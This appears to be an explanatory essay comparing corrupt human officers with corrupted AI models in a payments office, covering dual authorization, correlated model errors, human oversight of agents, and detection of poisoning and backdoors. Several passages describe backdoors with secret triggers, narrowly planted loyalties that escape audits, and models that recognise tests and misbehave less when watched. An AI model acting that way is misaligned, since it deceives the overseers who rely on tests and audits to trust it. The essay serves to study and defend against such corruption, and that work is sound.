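Organisations use the same reasoning with people. Under the two-person rule, an action goes ahead only if two authorised people approve it. NIST's catalogue of security controls, *SP 800-53, Rev. 5*, calls this dual authorization, and myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* gives the text of the control, which recommends it against insider threats. If two officers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that both are corrupt is 0.25 per cent.

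Collusion can remove this benefit completely. Suppose that when only one of the two officers is corrupt, the attempt to recruit the honest one succeeds half the time. The chance that exactly one starts out corrupt is $2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.095$, so recruitment adds 0.0475 to the original 0.0025. The total is 0.05, the same as for one officer working alone. In practice, recruitment would succeed less often if honest colleagues reported it. The control's text suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder, and it warns that waiting for two approvals can be a risk in an emergency.

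A shared boss can corrupt both officers without either approaching the other. If two officers each obeyed a dishonest manager 42 per cent of the time, as people did in the die-roll game, and decided separately, both would approve about 18 per cent of the time. Real officers may behave differently, but 18 per cent is far higher than 0.25 per cent.

Separation of duties gives different parts of a job to different people. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, this reduces the risk of abuse "without collusion", and staff who control access to a system should not also run its audits. In the payments office, one clerk might maintain the supplier register while an officer approves invoices. A bribed officer then can't add a sham company to the register. But a bribed clerk needs no accomplice, because an honest officer will pay any firm on the register. The division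 protects the office from the clerk only if the officer also checks the clerk's work, for instance by asking to see the supplier's original application.

Even three honest people can fail together if they share a false belief. On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. It also sent them nearly $894 million of loan principal by mistake. Three people had to approve the payment. BTW Media reports that all three thought ticking one field in the software would keep the principal inside the bank, but the instructions required three fields. The final on-screen warning did not include the total or the fact that the principal would leave the bank.

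Some lenders returned the money, and an appeals court later ruled that the bank could recover about $500 million from others, according to Insurance Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022). Nobody had corrupted the three reviewers, but an attacker would have needed to deceive them only once, about one field.

### Whether different models fail separately

One batch of poisoned data could reach models from three companies, even if a buyer chose them to serve as independent checkers. The models may have learned from the same public web pages, and their developers may buy training examples from the same contractors. A bribed engineer at one company, by contrast, cannot alter the weights at the other two.

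It is hard to measure how often a compromise spreads, but researchers have measured how often different models make the same ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models.

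A Google model and a model from a company called Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. An office that bought both for variety would have had two nearly identical checkers.

Newer models also make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was wrong about 8 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been wrong $3(0.08)^2(0.92) + (0.08)^3 \approx 0.018$, or 1.8 per cent, of the time, but it was wrong 6.8 per cent of the time. When one model made a mistake, another made the same mistake 64 per cent of the time, 7.7 times as often as expected by chance.

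Statisticians can convert such overlap into an equivalent number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\rho}$$

where $k$ is the number of models and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. The three models had a correlation of 0.56, which makes them worth 1.41 independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, on a task that asked whether one sentence followed from another. They were worth 2.18 votes. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise the figure above about 2.6, and Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, got only about two votes from 32 models on similar tasks.

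Unanimity among models is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent if the models had been independent. Voting can even give worse results than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the right answer was often outvoted.

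Kohli estimated that a panel of ten people is worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same tasks, roughly twice as many as the models. The estimate is probably too favorable to people, because each panel's answers were drawn at random from 100 annotators who had no shared boss or office, and their majority answer also counted as the correct one.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports a wider gap in forecasting. The errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on people. But part of that 0.77 comes from the events themselves. When something unlikely happens, all sensible forecasts turn out too low, even independent ones.

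The overlap also depends heavily on the task. In Kohli's test, Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors of any pair, with a correlation of 0.60. *Response drift across frontier large language models* measured a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on a different set of 62 questions. An office would have to compare its candidate models on its own invoices, because results from other tasks could overstate or understate the overlap.

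Hossain and colleagues found that mixing leading models with small open ones does add independence. The correlation between their errors was 0.07, compared with 0.42 between leading models from different companies. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised the panel's equivalent number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and its accuracy from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent. But a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3 per cent, so the extra independence did not make up for the small models' mistakes.

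Choosing a panel's members carefully may work better than adding more. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two that duplicated the others. This increased a measure of the panel's diversity by 25 to 56 per cent and slightly improved its accuracy. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a warning sign of shared errors that an office could check in advance. They compared the writing of 38 models in pairs, using a compression program to measure the patterns each pair had in common. The least similar pairs shared about half as many errors beyond chance as the most similar pairs.

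All of these results concern mistakes by models that nobody had tampered with. They suggest that a forged invoice that deceives one model has a good chance of deceiving the next, but they do not show how often poisoned data or a backdoor would affect several models at once. A backdoor planted in one company's private training data might affect only that company's model, in which case using a second supplier would protect against it.

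### A person who oversees an agent

Many offices would rather pair a machine with a person than with another machine. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using 16 dark patterns, each on its own imitation shopping, social media or video website. They first ran six AI agents on all 16 sites. OpenAI's Operator did best, avoiding 11 of the dark patterns by itself and stopping to ask the user about the other five.

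They then recruited 22 people, who did not know that the study was about dark patterns. Each person did eight tasks alone and oversaw Operator on the other eight. When overseeing, they watched a recording of the agent and could pause it, skip the task if they disagreed with what the agent was doing, or let it continue, which counted as approval. The table gives the average share of traps that people avoided, with each trap counted equally.

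| Traps | People alone | People overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 72% | 85% |
| The 11 that Operator avoided by itself | 90% | 98% |
| The 5 where Operator stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |

Oversight helped overall, but nearly all the remaining failures came in the five tasks where the agent had handed the decision to the person. In one, a website falsely implied that users had to register. Only 25 per cent of overseers avoided that trap, compared with 40 per cent of people working alone. Several participants thought compulsory registration was normal. By contrast, 80 per cent of overseers handled a pre-ticked box correctly, but only 33 per cent of people working alone did, perhaps because the agent's question drew attention to it.

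Tang and colleagues write that overseers were less likely to fall for the trap in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show an improvement in only ten. In four others, nobody fell for the trap in either condition, and in two the overseers did worse. Only about 11 people faced each trap in each condition, so one person's choice could change a result by nine percentage points.

Some of the improvement also came because overseers often skipped a task when the agent did something unexpected, which the study counted as avoiding the trap. A payments officer who rejected every odd-looking invoice would also stop more fraud, but genuine suppliers would go unpaid.

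Oversight caused other problems. People paid attention to what the agent was doing and missed the rest of the page. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66 per cent of cases, compared with 59 per cent when they worked alone. One participant had not seen the products that the agent did not choose. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and 13 said they had to guess why it had made a choice. Several were unhappy about losing control, especially over spending money.

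The people and the agents tended to fail on the same traps, but for different reasons. People skimmed the page or followed habit, while some agents detected a problem and carried on anyway. Claude 3.7, for example, detected a duplicate item in the shopping cart and still went to the checkout. When people working alone faced the same trick, 70 per cent of them corrected it. A human check is most useful against mistakes like this, where the person knows what they wanted and can see that the result is different.

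### When a human check is independent

A person adds an independent check if they can reach a different conclusion from the machine and act on it. That requires evidence the machine did not supply, enough time to examine it, and the authority to say no. An officer who only reads the model's summary of the register lacks such evidence, because a false entry would lead both to the same error. The officer could get it by phoning the supplier on a number from an old paper file.

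The order of the two judgements also matters. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which people agreed more often with an AI system's decision when they saw it before forming their own. An office could have the officer record a decision before seeing the model's, at least for large payments.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that users who get used to frequent confirmation prompts start approving actions without scrutiny. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with AI agents and found that 80 involved users who had let the agent approve its own actions, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. These reports do not show how common the habit is, since people seldom report sessions that went well. The Singapore document also cites a more encouraging finding by Anthropic,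 that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They may have learned which actions need checking.

Checking invoices gives much more protection than approving them unread. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt, and an officer who examines an invoice properly misses one fraud in five. The chance that a given fraudulent invoice gets through is then $0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.01$. If the officer examines only one invoice in ten and approves the rest unread, the chance rises to $0.05 \times (0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.2) = 0.046$, close to the 0.05 it would be with no officer.

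When work arrives too quickly, a checker can end up merely approving it, even though no one chose this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers of fast, high-volume systems stop maintaining their own understanding of the task, and that this can continue for a long time before a failure is visible. One officer working 1,700 hours a year would have about a minute for each of the office's 100,000 invoices, which is enough time to click "approve" but seldom enough to phone a supplier.

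## Whether corruption can be found, undone and deterred

An officer who approves invoices without reading them will let some fraud through, and the office then has to discover it later. The longer that takes, the more the fraud tends to cost. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, collected 2,402 completed cases in which people had defrauded the organisation they worked for. According to its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a typical fraud lasted 12 months before it was detected. The median cost was $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and $1.115 million for those that lasted more than five years.

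Investigators described the largest case they had recently handled, but only if they were reasonably sure who was responsible, so the data leave out frauds that nobody noticed or solved. Many of the culprits acted purely for themselves and were not corrupt in the sense used here, although 45 per cent of the cases involved bribery, conflicts of interest or similar abuses.

### Finding a corrupt person

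Employers usually start with vetting. In 64 per cent of the ACFE cases, the employer had run a background check on the culprit before hiring them, and 88 per cent of those checks had found nothing wrong. This fits the British finding that most insiders decide to misuse their access only after they join. Checks may still prevent some fraud, since these figures leave out applicants whom a check kept from joining and defrauding that employer.

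Monitoring people after they join should help with that. The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency used to reinvestigate people with security clearances at intervals, and now relies mainly on continuous vetting. Automated checks search criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and Continuous Vetting*. When a check produces an alert, the agency's staff decide whether it is valid and worth investigating.

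*Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article on a recruitment site's blog, gives a rate of about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every 100 people enrolled. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reports that the scheme covers about 948,000 employees of private contractors. At that rate, they would generate nearly 11,000 alerts a quarter. An alert may concern an arrest or an unpaid debt, so the number does not show how many disloyal people the scheme finds. The scheme would probably have found little on Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba for almost no money.

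Tips from colleagues and outsiders expose more fraud than any formal procedure does. In the ACFE survey, tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Employees supplied 55 per cent of the tips, and customers, suppliers and other outsiders about a third. Employee tips therefore exposed roughly a quarter of all the frauds. An office that replaces 200 officers with a model loses most of those tips, although a supplier who has lost business unfairly can still complain.

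Colleagues may have had warning signs to notice. Investigators said that 84 per cent of the culprits had shown at least one, most often living beyond their means. But the investigators were looking back at people they already knew to be guilty, and the survey did not measure how often honest employees show the same signs. Frauds by senior people also took longer to detect, lasting a median of 23 months for owners and executives and 8 months for ordinary employees.

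Some security agencies also use the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) drew on 57 studies to estimate its accuracy. In these studies, which all concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, the polygraph distinguished lies from truth well above chance but far from perfectly. Screening employees is harder because the questions are vague. An employee who is asked whether they have ever revealed classified information may not know what counts.

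The council worked out what would happen if an agency tested 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed a more accurate test than the research supported.

| How the agency sets the test | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| To avoid accusing loyal staff | 2 | 8 | 39 |

With the stricter setting, a person who fails has only about a 1 in 200 chance of being a spy. This is mainly because spies are so rare that even a modest error rate among loyal staff produces far more false alarms than correct detections. The US Department of Energy, whose laboratories the council had been asked to consider, stopped using the polygraph for general screening in October 2006 (Cumming, 2007, *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*).

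An inaccurate test can still produce confessions. The National Research Council found no evidence that people confess more readily during a real polygraph test than during a fake one they believe is real. It also warned that officials who trust the polygraph too much may relax other precautions, in which case a spy who passes would be safer than if nobody had tested them.

### How a hash reveals a change

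An office can detect a change in a file far more precisely than a change in an officer. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short number. A common version, SHA-256, produces 256 binary digits, usually written as 64 letters and numerals. The same file always gives the same hash, and a tiny change gives a very different one. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, although the two words differ by only one bit in the usual text encoding.

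When the office accepts a model, it calculates the hash $H(\text{original})$ and stores it somewhere an intruder cannot reach. Later it checks whether

$$H(\text{current file}) = H(\text{original})$$

If the two hashes differ, the file has changed. If they match, the file is almost certainly the same, because an accidental change has about a 1 in $2^{256}$ chance of leaving the hash unaltered, and $2^{256}$ is a number with 78 digits. Nobody is publicly known to have deliberately produced two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

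A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since someone took the hash. If an attacker had already poisoned the training data, the backdoor was in the model before then, and the hash will match every time the office checks it. Similarly, a photograph taken on an officer's first day can confirm that the same person comes to work each morning, but not that the officer was honest when hired. A hash published by the developer can reveal that the model was swapped on its way to the office, but not that an engineer at the developer corrupted it before the hash was taken.

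Signed records suit the register better than a hash of the whole register, because its contents legitimately change every day. Each clerk signs every entry with a secret digital key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. If someone alters the entry afterwards, the signature no longer fits. Each record can also include the hash of the previous one, so that rewriting an old entry breaks every later link in the chain.

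Developers can record training data in a similar way, noting each batch's supplier, arrival time and hash. Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditable records of what data a developer used and where it came from, along with tamper-proof logs.

Once investigators know that one signed entry or batch of training data is false, they can use the signature to find everything else from the same source. A signature does not stop a bribed clerk, or a thief with the clerk's key, from entering a false approval.

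### Looking for corruption directly

Without a trustworthy hash or record, the office has to look for signs of corruption in the documents or the model. One simple filter rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) found that such a filter detected documents containing strange strings of characters but could not separate naturally worded forgeries from genuine documents.

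Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, looked for coordination between documents. Their method, TRACE, measures how strongly each word in the retrieved documents pushes the model towards an answer, and raises an alarm if the same influential words keep appearing in different documents. They tested it on three small models against an attack that planted five documents for each question. At a balanced setting, TRACE detected about 88 per cent of the attacks and raised false alarms on 13 per cent of the questions whose documents were all genuine.

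Honest documents also agree with one another, often because they are right. Chen and colleagues put together 17 sets in which at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, and the false-alarm rate rose to 39 per cent. The sample is small, but the problem is built into the method, which detects agreement without identifying its cause.

TRACE would have the same problem as the polygraph if attacks were rare. If 10 of 10,000 questions were attacked, it would detect about 9 of the attacks and raise roughly 1,300 false alarms. These false alarms would do much less harm than the polygraph's, though, because a clerk can compare a suspicious document with its source in a few minutes and nobody's career depends on the result.

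The payments office would have a more basic problem. On its balanced setting, TRACE responds only if the same phrase stands out in at least four of the five retrieved documents, so a single false entry in a supplier register would never trigger it.

Bit flips are easier to detect, because the correct values of the weights are known. A hash of the stored file may miss them, since an attacker can flip a bit in the computer's memory after the model has loaded. Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *LM-Fix*, therefore tested the running model. They ran a fixed text through the uncorrupted model and stored the last layer's output, then later ran the same text again and compared the two outputs. Changing a weight almost anywhere in the model usually alters this output.

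The researchers flipped single bits at random, 500,000 times in each of ten models. With a test text of 200 tokens, the check caught between 91.1 and 99.8 per cent of the flips, depending on the model, and nearly every case in which several bits had flipped. It increased running time by about 1 to 8 per cent. Most of the flips it missed were in the least significant digits and had no meaningful effect on how well the model predicted text. It also caught every attempt at two published attacks, though the researchers tried these on only one model.

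Tahmasivand and colleagues do not report how often the check flags an unaltered model. An exact comparison should never do so if the hardware repeats its calculations exactly, but an office would need to confirm that on its own machines. The check also shares the main weakness of a hash, which is that it cannot detect corruption already present when the office stored the reference numbers.

Corruption that enters during training is the hardest kind to find. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, May 2026) found that narrowly planted loyalties escaped outside audits. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) found that harmful training data passed safety screening.

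### Undoing the damage

An office that finds a false entry can restore the register from a clean copy, and one that finds altered weights can reload the original file. Tahmasivand and colleagues could repair individual weights from a small store of reference data, more than 100 times faster than reloading the whole model. All these repairs require clean data. If the office keeps backups for 30 days and the forger edited the register 60 days ago, every backup contains the forgery. A model poisoned in training may never have had a clean version, and its developer might have to go back to a copy saved before the bad data arrived, or train it again.

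Restoring the model does not undo the decisions it has already made. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a corrupted coding model that writes nearly all new software at American companies. Its developer discovers the corruption nine months after release. By then nobody can separate the safe code from the poisoned code, so companies and the government have to rewrite their systems from scratch.

The payments office would have a smaller version of this problem. At 100,000 invoices a year, the model would have handled 75,000 in nine months. If an officer needed 15 minutes to recheck each one, the review would take 18,750 hours, or about a year's work for 11 officers.

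If a model was corrupted, the office could shorten the review by running the same 75,000 invoices through a clean model and re-examining only those on which the two models disagreed. If they disagreed on 2 per cent, the review would shrink to 1,500 invoices and 375 hours. This works only if the office has kept the invoices and can reconstruct the register as it stood on each date. Some disagreements would be harmless, because two sound models do not always give the same answer. The office cannot do the same with a bribed officer, because it cannot ask the officer as they were before the bribe to go through the files again.

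An employer can remove a corrupt employee but cannot restore them to an earlier state. In the ACFE cases, 68 per cent of culprits lost their jobs. Their replacements will have different debts and grievances, so an outsider who corrupted the old officer has to start again. A restored model has the same weaknesses as before. If the office reloads it without closing the route the attacker used, the attacker can repeat the attack.

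A corrupt officer can also confess. Peter Williams, who sold his employer's hacking tools, admitted how he had taken the code out of an isolated network. An officer could identify which invoices were false, who paid for them and which colleagues took part. The officer may lie, but investigators can check the story against bank statements and messages.

A language model will also explain itself if asked. Martin and Mercer warn against reading a model's step-by-step reasoning as a literal account of how it reached its answer, because the model generates the explanation by statistical prediction too. They add that people do not have full insight into their own decisions either. For example, the participants in the photograph experiment defended a choice they had never made. But an officer usually knows whether they took a bribe, while a model with altered weights may contain no information about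 who altered them, so the office needs its logs to find out.

The money is hard to recover in either case. In the ACFE survey, 56 per cent of organisations recovered nothing and only 15 per cent recovered everything, even though investigators had identified the culprits. An office that knows its model was altered, but not by whom, can sue nobody except perhaps its supplier.

### Who has something to lose

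An officer who takes a bribe risks prison, dismissal and disgrace. How much this deters people is hard to measure, because surveys of fraud leave out those who considered it and decided against it. Conviction is far from certain, even for those who are caught. The organisations in the ACFE survey referred 54 per cent of cases to law enforcement, down from 69 per cent in the 2008 edition, and 72 per cent of the referrals led to a conviction. These figures imply a conviction in about 39 per cent of detected cases.

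Employers can end up protecting a culprit's reputation because they are worried about their own. Among organisations that did not refer a case, 35 per cent gave fear of bad publicity as a reason. Owners and executives also escaped internal punishment more often, in 12 per cent of cases compared with 2 per cent for managers and ordinary employees.

None of these threats can deter a payments model, which has no salary or liberty to lose. Deterrence has to target the people around it, and above all the attacker. Martin and Mercer suggest persuading outsiders that any attempt to plant or manipulate an AI insider would be stopped and made public.

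That is harder than it sounds, because discovering that someone altered a machine does not reveal who did it. Suppose that an attacker expects to gain $G$ and would regard punishment as a loss of $L$. The risk outweighs the gain if

$$p_{\text{found}} \times p_{\text{named}} \times L > G$$

where $p_{\text{found}}$ is the chance that someone discovers the corruption and $p_{\text{named}}$ is the chance that investigators then identify the attacker. If the owner of the sham company hopes to gain $100,000 and would regard prison as equivalent to losing $1 million, the overall chance of punishment has to exceed 10 per cent.

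Suppose an office has a 30 per cent chance of discovering a bribed officer, who then names the briber 80 per cent of the time in return for a lighter sentence. The briber has a 24 per cent risk of being identified, which is enough to deter them. If the office has a 60 per cent chance of discovering an altered model but can trace the attack only 10 per cent of the time, the attacker's risk is 6 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how an office could get better at finding corruption and still deter it less. Signed records and logs help with both discovery and tracing. An attacker working from another country may face little risk even if investigators identify them.

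When nobody can identify the attacker, the consequences fall on others. The office loses the money, and the officer who approved the model's recommendation may lose their job. In the Horizon scandal, courts punished subpostmasters for shortfalls that faulty software had wrongly recorded. Punishing the person using a machine deters nothing if they could not have seen or prevented the fault, and it gives them a reason to hide problems.

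It makes more sense to assign responsibility in advance to people who control something. One manager could answer for changes to the register and another for updates to the model, each with the authority to refuse them. A contract could make the supplier pay for losses caused by a model that was already corrupt when delivered. Banerjee and Aarne note that developers also have a reputation to protect. Martin and Mercer raise the possibility that a body such as the UK AI Security Institute could keep records of wrongdoing by AI systems, similar to criminal records. Such a record would not change the model's behaviour, but it could reduce the developer's sales.

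### Asking the same question again

An office can copy a model, start every copy in the same state and question it thousands of times. It can also change only one detail between tests. To find out whether a model favours a supplier, for example, the office could submit 1,000 invoices under that supplier's name and the same 1,000 under another. A human officer would notice the repetition. Ulery and colleagues waited about seven months before showing fingerprint examiners the same prints again.

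Repetition gives a measurable degree of confidence. If a model wrongly approves a share $f$ of a certain kind of invoice, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests without a mistake is

$$(1-f)^n$$

For $f = 0.001$ and $n = 3{,}000$, this is about 5 per cent. An office that runs 3,000 tests and finds no errors can therefore be fairly confident that the true error rate is below one in a thousand.

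The calculation applies only to invoices like the ones in the test, so it gives no assurance about a backdoor triggered by a secret string. If the string were eight random lower-case letters, there would be about 209 billion possibilities. Trying them all at 1,000 per second would take more than six years, and a real tester would not know the string's length or where it had to appear.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In November 2026 OpenAI published a system card, a document describing a model's tests and risks, for GPT-6.2 Astra. As quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), it reported more signs that the model recognised it was being evaluated. Suppose a model wrongly approves 1 per cent of suspicious invoices in ordinary use, but none when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests in ten, an office that tests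 it on 1,000 suspicious invoices should expect to see one wrong approval, compared with ten for the same number in ordinary use.

People do this too, and usually more easily, since an officer who knows that an inspector is in the building will follow the rules that day. Dror and colleagues avoided this problem by having a colleague present old fingerprints to examiners as ordinary casework. An office could mix test invoices into a model's daily work, with real supplier names and the usual spelling mistakes, and block the payments afterwards. It could test its officers the same way, but only occasionally, because officers remember and talk to one another.

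| Stage | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Finding it | Tips expose more known frauds than any other method; background checks usually find nothing, and polygraph screening accuses many loyal people or misses most spies | A hash reveals later changes to a file, but not corruption that was already there; planted loyalties and harmful training data can escape checks |
| Undoing it | The employer can dismiss the person, who may confess and explain; past decisions remain | The office can restore a clean copy, if it has one, and rerun old cases; past decisions remain |
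| Deterring it | Prison, dismissal and disgrace are real risks, though many detected culprits are never convicted | The machine has nothing to lose; deterrence depends on identifying the attacker and on people who answer for the system |
| Testing it | Tests are slow and few, and people remember them | Thousands of identical tests are possible, but they can miss a secret trigger, and the model may recognise them |
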